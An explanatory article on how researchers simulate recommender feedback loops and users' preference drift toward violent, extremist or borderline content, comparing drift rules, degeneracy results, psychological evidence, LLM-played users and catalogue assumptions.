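# Simulating how recommender feedback loops increase users' affinity for problematic content

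## What the feedback loop is and why researchers simulate it

A recommender system is software that picks what each person sees from a catalogue too large to browse. It might choose the next video or song, or the order of a news feed. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), such systems now select content on many of the world's largest platforms. The feedback loop arises because the system records how people respond to its suggestions and uses those responses to choose later ones.

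The loop causes most concern when part of the catalogue is problematic, meaning a platform or researcher labels it harmful or borderline. The usual examples are graphic violence, near-nudity, misinformation and extremist propaganda. If people come to like what they see often, someone with a faint interest in violent clips may get more of them, like them more, and then get more still. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 study from Harvard and Facebook by Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, calls this preference amplification.

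A well-known version of the worry appeared in March 2018 in Tufekci (2018), *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a New York Times opinion piece. Tufekci described watching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube and then being recommended white supremacist rants. She also reported that a new account that started with Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders ended up among conspiracy videos, and that videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but pointed to a Wall Street Journal investigation with similar conclusions. Tufekci compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving more sugar and fat while "our tastes adjust". It could be true that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos without it being true that users come to want them.

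*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) cites growing concern about narrowing exposure and shifting interests. It uses separate symbols for the recommender's internal model and the user's actual interest. It defines "filter bubble" as the limited selection a recommender serves and "echo chamber" as the change in the user's interest under repeated exposure. Most later simulations keep some form of this distinction.

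### One turn of the loop

Consider a video feed that shows a user one clip at a time. In each turn, the recommender scores the clips and shows one, the user responds, and the recommender updates its estimate of the user. The user may also change slightly from the interaction.

The scores in the Kalimeris model come from matrix factorization. This method starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, where a filled cell records a rating or a like. Almost every cell is empty because each user has watched only a small fraction of the catalogue. Matrix factorization represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called the user vector and the item vector. These are fitted so that combining a user vector with an item vector roughly reproduces the known cells, and the same combination then fills in the unknown ones. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for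 Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives 20 to 100 numbers per list as typical. Some of the numbers track something recognisable, such as comedy versus drama, while others have no meaning a person could identify.

The combination is the inner product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose there are two features, comedy and violence, and the recommender's current estimate of the user is (1, 0.4). A stunt compilation with features (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The table gives invented figures for a catalogue of three clips, of which only the street fight is problematic.

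| Clip | Features (comedy, violence) | Score | Predicted chance of a like | Chance of appearing, β = 1 | Chance of appearing, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch comedy | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 73% | 44% | 54% |
| Stunt compilation | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 67% | 32% | 30% |
| Graphic street fight | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 60% | 24% | 16% |

Two functions turn the scores into percentages. The sigmoid, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts one clip's score s into the predicted chance that the user will like that clip on seeing it. A score of zero gives 50%, and the chance approaches 100% for large positive scores and 0% for large negative ones. The softmax gives the chance that the clip appears. It raises e to the power β × s for every clip and divides each result by the total, so the chances add up to 100%. If the catalogue doubled, a clip's softmax value would fall because the total would include more clips,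 but its sigmoid value would stay the same.

The recommender's sharpness, β, controls how strongly it favors high-scoring clips. At β = 0 every clip would have the same chance of being shown, and as β grows the top-scoring clip's chance approaches 1. A very sharp recommender would show this user the sketch comedy every time, and would gather no evidence about the street fight while the comedy scored highest.

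Suppose the street fight comes up and the user likes it. The recommender had predicted 60%, so its error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A standard learning rule multiplies the error by the item vector and by a step size, here 1, and adds the result to the user vector. This moves the user vector from (1, 0.4) to (1, 0.8). At β = 2, the chance that the fight appears next time rises from 16% to 27%. The chance for the stunt compilation also rises, from 30% to 33%, because it shares the violence feature, even though the user has not reacted to it. If the user had scrolled past the fight, its chance would have dropped to about 7%.

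The remaining step is disputed. After seeing the fight, the user may like fights slightly more, slightly less, or the same as before. A user's affinity is how likely they are to respond positively to a given kind of item, and a change in it is called preference drift. Kalimeris and colleagues include drift in their model, and other researchers leave it out.

### Exposure, engagement, estimate and taste

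The feedback loop involves four quantities. Exposure is what appears in the feed. Engagement is what the user does with it, such as clicking, liking or watching to the end. The recommender's estimate is the user vector it has fitted and the predictions based on that vector. Taste is how the user would really respond to content. People often confuse these quantities, usually by mistaking a rise in exposure, engagement or the recommender's estimate for a rise in taste.

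The toy example shows how misleading that can be. Suppose the user's real taste is the vector (1, 2), which puts their taste for violence well above the recommender's starting guess, and nothing in the feed can change it. As likes and skips accumulate, the recommender's estimate approaches (1, 2). These are the figures for the street fight at β = 2.

| Street fight clip | At the start | After the recommender has learned |
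|---|---|---|
| Exposure: share of recommendations | 16% | 67% |
| Engagement: likes per 100 recommendations of any clip | 14 | 59 |
| Estimate: predicted chance of a like | 60% | 88% |
| Taste: real chance of a like | 88% | 88% |

The feed is now two-thirds street fights and likes for fight clips have quadrupled, but the user's tastes have not changed. Both changes come entirely from the recommender learning about a taste the user had before the first clip. This may still be a bad outcome, since a platform might not want to serve anyone such a feed, but the remedy and the blame would be different if the user's tastes had drifted.

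Exposure and engagement can also diverge. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, simulated 600 users with fixed tastes and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. In one run, users picked at random from the recommendations, much as an auditing bot would. For users whose history began with a single far-right item, far-right items grew from roughly 13% of recommendations to around 17% over 20 steps. A researcher who measured only exposure in this run would have reported amplification. In another run, users chose according to their tastes, and they never picked extreme items more often than they would have without a recommender.

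### Problematic content and its prevalence

Platforms call their work on problematic content "integrity". *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Facebook's AI group, defines this work as keeping posts and behaviour within a platform's published policies. Violations are hard to identify. A photograph of a bloody body probably breaks the rules, but a photograph of a birth may not, and a slur can be harmless when its targets have adopted it for themselves. Platforms also prefer to limit the spread of borderline material that breaks no rule, such as clickbait and some false news. Simulations often focus on this material because platforms can remove outright violations, while borderline items stay in the catalogue and can still be recommended.

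In the models, prevalence (α) is the share of the catalogue that is problematic. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), the Facebook team's plain-language account of the Kalimeris model, uses this definition. Platforms tend to publish a different figure under the same name. Meta's *Prevalence* page defines it as the share of views that went to violating content, because one post may reach a million people or nobody. By that measure, violent and graphic content made up 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

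The researcher sets the catalogue share, α, at the start of a simulation, and the loop produces the share of views. In the toy example, α stays at one third while the problematic share of recommendations climbs from 16% to 67%. A more realistic catalogue might hold 99 comedy sketches and one street fight, so that α is 1%. For the same user, the fight's share of the feed would rise from 0.3% to 7% at β = 2 and end at 60% at β = 5. So a low α gives little protection to a user with a strong taste for the material. A low platform-wide share of views gives little protection either, because it could be an average over many people who see none of the material and a few who see a lot.

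### Why logs cannot settle the question

A platform's logs can record exposure and engagement, but taste has to be inferred. Dividing likes by showings is an unreliable way to infer it, because the ratio can rise when taste hasn't changed. The ratio works in the toy example, where it is 88% both before and after. But a real catalogue holds thousands of street fights, and a recommender with more data gets better at finding the ones that suit a particular user, which raises the ratio. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes the general problem as confounding, in which a user's preferences affect the current click both directly and through the recommendations that earlier clicks produced.

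To know how a recommender changes what a person watches, researchers would need a record of the same person over the same months without it, which is impossible to get. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) review the usual substitutes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Panel studies record what real people clicked but not what the site offered them. Audits, in which bots or volunteers follow recommendations by a fixed rule, record the offers but not what a person would have chosen. The researchers instead train several bots on one real user's viewing history, then have one bot continue with that user's real choices while the others follow only recommendations. On YouTube, the bots that followed recommendations ended up, on average, with less partisan viewing than the bot that followed the user's choices. This design separates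 the recommender's influence from the user's, but it cannot measure how exposure changes a user's preferences over time, because bots have no preferences to change.

Platforms can run randomised experiments on live users, which give causal estimates for groups of people. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists their limits as platform policies, short observation windows and poor scalability. Short windows are the most serious limit here because drift may build up over months or years.

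### What a simulation can establish

In a simulation, the researcher defines the user's taste and can read it at every step. The researcher can also run the same user through the same year twice, once with the recommender and once without. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues for simulation on the grounds that real platforms and datasets differ in too many ways at once for a clean comparison, whereas simulated ones can be made to differ only in the ways the researcher chooses.

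A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, compare many recommender simulations to Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, in which one simple preference among simulated residents is enough to produce segregation. Schelling's model has almost nothing in common with a real city, but it still showed that such a preference could cause segregation, though not that it actually had. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues are similarly modest about their own model, which they liken to an "existence proof".

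Small implementation choices can also reverse a simulation's result. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and repeatedly retrained the recommender on the behaviour it had influenced. Similar users' choices came to overlap more than they would have under an ideal recommender that always knew what each user wanted. Winecoff and colleagues spent months rebuilding that simulation. They at first paired similar users by their true preferences, whereas the original had paired them by the recommender's estimates. With that difference, one line of code out of hundreds, matrix factorization made users' behaviour less alike than the ideal recommender did, the opposite of the original finding.

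For problematic content, the most important assumption is whether users' preferences can change. Chaney's simulated users have fixed preferences. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, clicking an item raises the user's interest in it and skipping it lowers that interest. Under fairly mild conditions, the user's interest in any item that the recommender keeps showing moves to an extreme. This happens even when the recommender picks items at random, but more slowly.

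## Deciding how exposure changes a simulated user

A simulation with preference drift needs a formula that calculates a user's taste at the next step from their present taste and the item they have just seen. Platform logs do not record taste, so the researcher has to choose the formula. That choice can determine the result regardless of what the recommender does, because some formulas move almost every user to an extreme while others prevent any user from reaching one.

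A small case is enough to compare the rules. A user's taste for violent clips is a point on a line where 0 is indifference, negative numbers are dislike, and 1 is the position of the graphic street fight. The user starts at 0.2, a faint liking, and then watches street fights one after another. No recommender is involved, so every difference in the table comes from the choice of rule.

| Rule | After 10 clips | After 20 | After 50 | Long run |
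|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Attraction | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Attraction with anchoring | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rotation | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Biased assimilation | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Boredom (response, not taste) | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.1 |
| Self-reinforcement | 0.52 | 1.35 | 23.5 | no limit |

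The rate of change is 0.1 per clip wherever a rule has one, though it means something slightly different in each row.

### Fixed taste, attraction and anchoring

The simulations by Chaney et al. and Horta Ribeiro et al. keep users' tastes fixed. This is unrealistic over a long period, but even researchers who believe tastes drift can use a fixed-taste run to measure how much of the amplification comes from the recommender's learning alone.

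Attraction moves a user's taste part of the way towards each item they consume. If x is the present taste, v the item's position and r the rate, the new taste is x + r(v − x). With r = 0.1, each clip closes a tenth of the gap, so a user who watches fight clips at v = 1 goes from 0.2 to 0.28 on the first clip and approaches 1 without passing it. The rule applies whether or not the user enjoyed the clip, so someone who starts at −0.2, a mild dislike of fights, reaches 0.58 after ten of them.

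Because attraction pulls users towards everything they see, their taste ends up near the average of the feed. If one clip in ten is a fight and the rest are comedies at 0 on the violence scale, the user who started at 0.2 would drift down to about 0.1. A recommender simulated with this rule can therefore *reduce* the taste for problematic content, if that content is rare and the recommender is not very sharp. Users also cannot drift beyond the most extreme item in the catalogue, so the researcher's choice of that item limits how much harm the simulation can show.

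Anchoring adds a second pull, with weight a, back towards the user's original taste x₀. The new taste is x + r(v − x) + a(x₀ − x), and the two pulls balance at (rv + ax₀)/(r + a). With both weights at 0.1, this is (0.1 + 0.02)/0.2 = 0.6, halfway between the user's original taste and the clip. With a = 0.01 the balance point is 0.93, and with a = 0.3 it is 0.4. Scaling both weights by the same factor changes how fast the user settles but not where.

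The anchor also affects what happens after the recommender stops showing fight clips. An anchored user's affinity returns to 0.2 on its own, while an unanchored user's stays at 1 unless other content changes it. A researcher who tests an intervention on anchored users has therefore assumed that the damage is reversible.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) uses an older form of anchoring, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group influence one another's opinions. The new opinion is λ[wv + (1 − w)x] + (1 − λ)x₀, where w is the share of the video that the user watches, λ is the user's susceptibility, and 1 − λ is the weight on the original opinion. With w = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, our user settles at 0.58 rather than 0.6. The results differ slightly because this form takes a weighted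 average of the original opinion and the already updated one, whereas the additive form applies both pulls to the present taste.

Those values of w are much lower than the ones in Davidson and Ye's simulations, where the watch share depends on agreement. They use w = 1/(1 + e^(−5xv)), so a user at 0.2 watches 73% of a clip at 1. With λ = 0.9, their main setting, that user jumps to 0.73 after one clip and settles at 0.92. With λ = 0.2, which they tried as a check, the user settles at 0.34. The user has an anchor in both cases, but it keeps the user near 0.2 only with the lower λ.

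The population results fit this. Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 steps, with opinions from −1 to 1, and repeated each setting 50 times. When opinions started out clustered around neutral and the recommender was sharp, the average squared opinion, their measure of radicalisation, rose by about 69%. When the population started out divided into two camps, the same measure fell. Anchoring stops opinions from drifting without limit, but users can still become much more extreme, so a simulation report that says only that its users are "anchored" omits the number needed to judge how far they can move.

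### Rotation and biased assimilation

The rules so far treat a taste for violence as a single number. Most recommender models represent a user's tastes as a vector, so a rule must also specify what happens to the user's other tastes. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021), an open-source Python package for simulating recommenders, has an optional step that rotates the user's vector towards the item the user chose.

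The method is called spherical linear interpolation. For a user vector p and an item vector q, both of length 1 and separated by an angle θ, the new user vector is [sin((1 − r)θ)·p + sin(rθ)·q]/sin θ. Each choice shrinks the angle by the fraction r. If the two features are comedy and violence, a user at (0.98, 0.20) is 78 degrees from a purely violent clip at (0, 1). Choosing ten such clips with r = 0.1 reduces the angle to 27 degrees and moves the user to (0.46, 0.89).

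The user's taste for comedy has halved, although they never disliked a comedy they watched. Rotation keeps the vector's length constant, so a gain in one direction requires a loss in another. This suits a person with a fixed amount of viewing time better than a person with a fixed capacity for enjoyment. It also prevents users from losing interest in everything. Plain attraction allows this because a user who sees clips from all directions drifts towards the origin, where every score is close to zero.

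Under biased assimilation, users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, take this rule from research on opinion polarisation. The rule adds r(p·q)q to the user vector p, where q is the item vector and p·q is the inner product, and then rescales the result to length 1. The user moves towards the item when the inner product is positive and away from it when the inner product is negative.

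Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a user sees the same item forever, the user's vector converges to q when p·q starts positive and to −q when it starts negative. At a constant rate r, the quantity 1/(p·q)² − 1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + r)² at each step. The figures in the table therefore change slowly at first, because a weak liking produces a weak pull, and then faster. The viewer who starts at −0.2 moves in the negative direction and reaches −0.47 after ten clips, whereas attraction would have taken them to 0.58. A viewer at exactly 0 never moves, but the smallest push either way starts a lasting drift in that direction.

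Under biased assimilation, the same feed of problematic content produces both enthusiasts and opponents. The average taste in the population may hardly change, so a researcher has to look at the spread. This polarisation can occur without personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work in which everyone sees the same randomly chosen content and the population still splits into two poles. A researcher therefore has to run the same users with a non-personalised feed before treating polarisation as evidence against the recommender.

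Under this rule, a recommender can also raise engagement by picking any item the user likes slightly and showing it repeatedly until the user likes it more. Dean and Morgenstern show that the total shortfall from perfect engagement then stays below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. High engagement at the end of such a run may mean only that users have adapted to a poor recommender.

### Boredom

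Repetition can also make people like content less. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of recommendations that are too similar, and they point out that this boredom creates a negative feedback loop, the reverse of what they model. As the recommender shows a user more fights, the user likes fewer of them, and the recommender then shows fewer.

A sensible minimal way to model this leaves taste alone and subtracts a temporary satiation term from the response, which becomes x − bm. Here m is a running measure of recent exposure that moves a tenth of the way to 1 whenever the user sees a fight and a tenth of the way to 0 whenever they see something else. With b = 0.3, our user's response falls from 0.2 to roughly zero after ten fights and levels out at −0.1. After a break from fights, it climbs back to 0.2. Reversing the sign of the attraction rule would work badly, because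 the user would move away from the item faster and faster and pass −1 within ten clips.

The effect of boredom depends heavily on what the simulated user gets bored with. If they tire of violence in general, boredom protects them. If they tire of one particular clip, the recommender can show them another fight, and the protection disappears. If they tire of fights of a certain intensity, boredom could make things worse, because they would then respond only to more brutal clips. This last version is closest to the escalation Tufekci described, and it doesn't require a lasting attraction to violence.

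### When interest degenerates

Jiang and colleagues ask which properties of a rule are enough to drive a user's interest to an extreme, instead of picking one rule. They follow a user's interest μ in a single item that the recommender never stops showing, and allow each change in μ to be partly random.

Jiang and colleagues' weaker result gives conditions for what they call weak degeneracy, in which interest will, with probability 1, eventually exceed any bound in one direction or the other, but may come back afterwards. This happens if there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling further, and if the probabilities vary smoothly with μ.

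Strong degeneracy means that interest goes to plus or minus infinity and does not come back. Two further conditions guarantee it. No single step may exceed some fixed size, and the *average* step must be upwards by more than some fixed amount when interest is very high and downwards by more than that amount when it is very low.

Only strong degeneracy should be called a runaway, because a simulated user can meet the conditions for weak degeneracy while their interest stays close to a fixed level. Many simulations add a little Gaussian noise at each step. If this is done to the anchored user who settles at 0.6, there is always a tiny chance that the noise pushes their interest higher, however high it already is, so the conditions for weak degeneracy hold. But with noise of standard deviation 0.05, reaching 1.6 would be a twelve-standard-deviation event, which nobody will ever see in a simulation.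 Above 0.6, the average step is back down, so strong degeneracy fails.

The test is simple when the rule is linear and has no noise, so that the new interest is (1 + k)μ + c. Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles at −c/k if k is between −2 and 0. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially away from that point, and if k is below −2, it swings back and forth ever more widely. In the street-fight example, attraction has k = −0.1 and c = 0.1, so interest settles at 1. Anchoring has k = −0.2 and c = 0.12, so it settles at 0.6. Self-reinforcement, the last row of the table, has k = +0.1 and c = 0, so each clip adds a tenth of the user's existing taste. Because k is positive, interest doesn't level off, and it reaches 23.5 after fifty clips. The drift function of Kalimeris and colleagues is also self-reinforcing, since it pushes users further in the direction they already lean.

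In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the sigmoid of μ, the user's interest in an item, gives the chance of a click. A click adds δ to μ and a skip subtracts it. When δ is positive, the conditions for strong degeneracy are met. At μ = 0.2 the chance of a click is 55%, so interest rises only slightly more often than it falls, but the imbalance grows as interest does. However, the simulation draws δ for each item from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest and a skip raises it. This is a form of boredom, and the average step moves interest back towards zero. Jiang and colleagues say that every item goes to an extreme, but the theorem does not apply to these items.

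With 100 items, shown five at a time over 5,000 steps, every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed the feed to about five items. A recommender that always had access to the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than two that had to infer them from clicks. Adding a little random error to that recommender made it faster still, because the errors brought up items that the user was more suggestible about than their current favourites. Larger errors slowed it down again.

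Since degeneration needs endless repetition, Jiang and colleagues also tried adding new items throughout the run. This stopped degeneration with a random recommender and with one that always tries unseen items first, even when the catalogue grew at a decreasing rate. A third recommender, which explores less, needed steady growth, and the all-knowing recommender failed at every growth rate they tried. The model treats items as independent, so liking one fight clip doesn't affect a user's interest in the next. If users instead develop a taste for violence as a category, a daily supply of new fight clips is equivalent to showing the same item repeatedly, and adding them would not stop degeneration.

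### What psychology supports

Researchers adopted most of these rules because they are simple. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) argues that a researcher should start from a documented psychological effect, write it as a formula, simulate it, and compare the predictions with data from a real recommender. The paper takes the first three steps for three effects and leaves the comparison to others.

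Attraction corresponds to mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In a well-known case from 1968, a student covered in a black bag attended a course at Oregon State University, and classmates were hostile at first but later became friendly. Curmei and colleagues cite a review of about 200 studies of the effect, though many used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them. In an experiment closer to recommendation, people saw pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each additional exposure raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

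That sevenfold difference suggests that a single rate won't fit all content. The rest of this evidence comes from banner advertisements and fashion designs. None of the experiments that Curmei and colleagues describe used violent, sexual or extremist material, which people may notice and resist in a way they don't with the shape of a product. Mere exposure makes attraction a reasonable hypothesis for problematic content, but we can't estimate its strength from these experiments.

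The second effect, hedonic adaptation, is the fading of pleasure or misery over time. Curmei and colleagues model it as a constant pull towards a baseline taste, whatever the recommender shows. This is the anchoring term on its own, so their combined model of mere exposure and hedonic adaptation is attraction with anchoring. They prove that the combined model stays bounded when the weights add up to no more than 1.

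The classic evidence is a study of lottery winners and people with paraplegia, which found that these life events had very little lasting effect on happiness. The studies closer to media use cover much shorter periods. On 100-point scales, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute, liking for a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days. These effects are large, but boredom explains them at least as well as anchoring does. Satiation with one song within a minute is not evidence that a person whose taste in music has changed over a year will change back.

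Davidson and Ye defend anchoring on different grounds, arguing that the Friedkin–Johnsen model has more empirical support than most models of opinion. That support comes from research on how people influence each other, and a stranger's video may not influence people in the same way as a colleague's argument.

The third effect, operant conditioning, is learning from reward and punishment, as when a hungry rat presses a button more and more often because food follows. To apply this to taste, Curmei and colleagues compare the user's rating of the current item with a weighted average of past ratings. A pleasant surprise moves the user's taste towards the item, and a disappointment moves it towards the item's opposite. In one dimension, taste x becomes x + r|s|(±v − x), where v is the item, s is the surprise, and the sign is plus when the surprise is pleasant. The surprise should be the current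 rating minus the average. The printed formula subtracts in the other order, which contradicts the paper's explanation and would make users grow fond of items that disappointed them.

This rule produces cycles. A recommender that always shows the top item finds something the user likes, the user likes it more, and each rating is higher than the last. Once the user's expectations catch up, a slightly worse experience counts as a disappointment, and taste falls much faster than it rose. For a user at 0.9 with r = 0.1, a surprise of 0.1 adds 0.001 if it is good and removes 0.019 if it is bad. Taste drops to nearly zero, the user is bored with everything for a while, and then the cycle restarts with another item. Sharper recommenders produce larger and more frequent swings.

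Curmei and colleagues found no report of such cycles in the psychological literature, and they say that linking conditioning to preferences is itself a stretch, because behaviourists studied what animals do rather than what they want. In the closest consumer experiment they cite, people chose between two online shops with different prices and delivery terms. Of the three effects, this one has the least support as a description of someone scrolling through videos. However, a platform could test for it by checking its logs for ratings that rise and then crash.

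They do not examine biased assimilation, which Dean and Morgenstern borrow from mathematical models of opinion. It seems to suit political material better than gore or near-nudity, because people can disagree with a political video.

On the basis of this work, Curmei and colleagues criticise the model of Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest in one kind of content, which no real person has. The objection is fair, but Jiang and colleagues note that their results also hold for interest measured on a bounded scale, where an infinite μ can stand for a 100% chance of a click. Rescaling does not answer Curmei and colleagues' other objection, that it is implausible for a user to end up consuming a single type of content with near certainty. They criticise the Kalimeris model for a different reason, which is that the recommender's estimate of a user directly affects the user's real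 taste.

Their simulations confirm that the results depend heavily on the rule for how exposure changes a user's preferences. The same patterns appeared when the recommender could see users' true preferences, so errors in learning those preferences were not the cause. They also built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have recently been moving. It did worse than an ordinary softmax recommender for users with fixed preferences, but better on both engagement and diversity for users who drift by mere exposure, because it kept moving their preferences into new areas. This manipulation would look like an improvement in a simulation that measured only engagement and diversity.

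All the formulas leave the researcher to choose what has to happen before the user changes. Curmei and colleagues do not distinguish between seeing an item and consuming it. Jiang and colleagues count both clicks and skips, which shift the user in opposite directions. Lucherini and colleagues count only the chosen item, and Davidson and Ye weight the effect by how much of the video the user watched. For borderline content, this choice determines whether scrolling past a violent thumbnail increases the user's taste for violence, reduces it or has no effect.

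### Users played by language models

Some recent simulations replace the response formula with a large language model. The researcher writes a description of a person, gives it to the model with a list of recommendations, and asks what this person would watch and how they would rate it. This lets the simulated user's response depend on the meaning of a title or plot summary, whereas the response formula uses only a list of numbers.

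*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows the method of Agent4Rec, a 2024 simulator. Each of its 200 simulated users has a taste summary that a language model wrote from a real person's history of films or books. Each also has three traits estimated from the same history: how active the person is, how closely their ratings follow the average, and how varied their choices are. The recommender retrains after each of eight rounds.

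Each simulated user went through two versions of the experiment. In the first, the prompt told users to broaden their horizons and watch some films outside their tastes, and their activity and variety traits were set to the maximum. In the second, the prompt told them to rely heavily on the recommender, and both traits were set to the minimum. Every system tested gave users more varied recommendations in the first version.

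To check realism, Feng and colleagues compared the simulated choices with those of the real people behind the profiles. Accuracy was 68%. The published precision and recall imply that the real people had chosen about half the test items, so guessing would score about 50%. A more serious problem is that accuracy was 68% for both prompts, although they describe opposite kinds of people and led to clearly different feeds. The check therefore cannot show which prompt better reproduces the real users' behaviour, which is what drives the loop.

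Ratings reveal a more specific problem.

| Rating | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 2 stars | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| 3 stars | 16.4% | 26.1% |
| 4 stars | 43.6% | 34.9% |
| 5 stars | 34.5% | 22.6% |

The simulated users almost never give one-star ratings. Feng and colleagues call the two rating distributions similar based on a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.125, where zero means the distributions are identical. But the measure depends on the direction in which it is computed, and the direction they used gives almost no weight to outcomes that the simulation leaves out. In the other direction, the divergence is about 0.25, mostly because of the missing one-star ratings. Strong dislike stops many people from going further into problematic content, so a simulated population without it is likely to overstate how far the feedback loop can spread.

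Simulators that use a language model also need a drift rule. Feng and colleagues describe no process that rewrites a user's taste profile between rounds. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) updates taste with an ordinary formula. Its simulated platform can use a language model to invent personas and to choose actions for selected users, while everyone else follows fixed rules. Users have short-term and long-term memories that fade exponentially, more slowly after strong engagement. Taste itself is a list of 50 numbers. Liking a video or watching more than 80% of it moves the list towards that video at a rate of 0.3, and skipping it within three seconds moves the list away at a rate of 0.2.

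If the 0.3 is applied as in the attraction rule, the user in our example would go from 0.2 to 0.87 after only five videos. The paper gives no evidence for the 0.3. It also lists tolerance of toxic content among the traits that stay fixed once a persona is created, so these users can come to like a category but can't become more tolerant of its toxic content.

According to the appendix, drift moves a user towards a compact description of each video's category and keywords, but the decision to watch compares the user with a different set of numbers, generated at random from a code for the video's keywords. If the program works that way, a user who comes to like dance videos would not respond any better to the next one. In the main text, the comparison uses the compact description, which would avoid the problem. Anyone building a simulation can test for this by raising a user's taste for one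 kind of video and checking that the user then likes more of those videos.

Using the language model for drift as well, by letting a persona accumulate memories and react to them, would have a different drawback, because the assumptions about drift would no longer be explicit. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, consider explicit assumptions about behaviour a main advantage of simulated users. With a formula, a reader can see that the anchoring weight is 0.1 and ask what happens at 0.01. A language model also has some tendency to let a persona change or stay the same, but nobody wrote it down, and it may shift with the wording of the prompt or the next version of the model. The researcher would have to measure it, for example by showing one persona fifty fight clips and asking at intervals for its reaction to a standard set of videos.

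Safety training may make chat models less accurate at simulating responses to harmful items, because it teaches them to refuse or discourage certain material and to speak disapprovingly of it. A model playing someone who enjoys extremist videos might skip them, report them, or have the character come to regret watching them. The results would then show low affinity, the feedback loop would not start, and an intervention tested on such users would seem to work when there had been nothing to prevent. A model could also make the opposite mistake and turn "likes violent clips" into a caricature who clicks on every one. Feng and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for harmful and harmless items, so their 68% is compatible with either mistake. A direct test would use clips matched for length, quality and popularity, half of them borderline, and compare the model's responses with those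 of the people it imitates. If the model matches people on the harmless clips but is less accurate on the borderline ones, safety training is a likely reason, and running the same personas on a version of the model without that training would help confirm it.

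## Choosing the catalogue, the harm labels and the starting users

After choosing a drift rule, the researcher still has to fill the catalogue, decide which items count as problematic and set the simulated users' initial preferences. These choices can determine how much problematic content the recommender shows before any user has clicked, so it is worth measuring their effect before running the loop.

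### A catalogue with 1% problematic items

Kalimeris and colleagues built two synthetic catalogues, each with 100,000 items and 15 features per item. In the uniform catalogue, every feature is an independent random number between −1 and 1, and no item has a harm label. In the mixture catalogue, each item has a 99% chance of being regular, with features anywhere between −1 and 0.8, and a 1% chance of being problematic, with all 15 features between 0.8 and 1.

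They reason that item features on a platform are often classifier scores, such as the estimated probability that a video contains violence or nudity, so high values mark problematic content. Under a literal reading, though, a problematic item in this catalogue scores high on all 15 classifiers at once. Very little real content does, since a beheading video, for example, usually isn't also pornography and vaccine misinformation.

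The mixture also makes problematic items nearly identical to one another. The cosine similarity of two item vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, averages about 0.996 for two problematic items and about 0.04 for two regular items. If a user likes one problematic item, the recommender therefore learns almost as much about the other thousand, whereas a like for a regular item gives it little information about the rest.

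The catalogue also has hardly any borderline content. A problematic item's features average 0.9, while the most extreme of the 99,000 regular items would usually average less than 0.5.

Kalimeris and colleagues take the 1% figure from Facebook's Community Standards Enforcement Report, which gives shares of views rather than of items. Those shares were also far below 1% at the time. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, put hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% of views. A quarter later, Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, reported 0.07% to 0.08% for hate speech and 0.05% for violent and graphic content. The figures were still low in the second quarter of 2026, when Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%.

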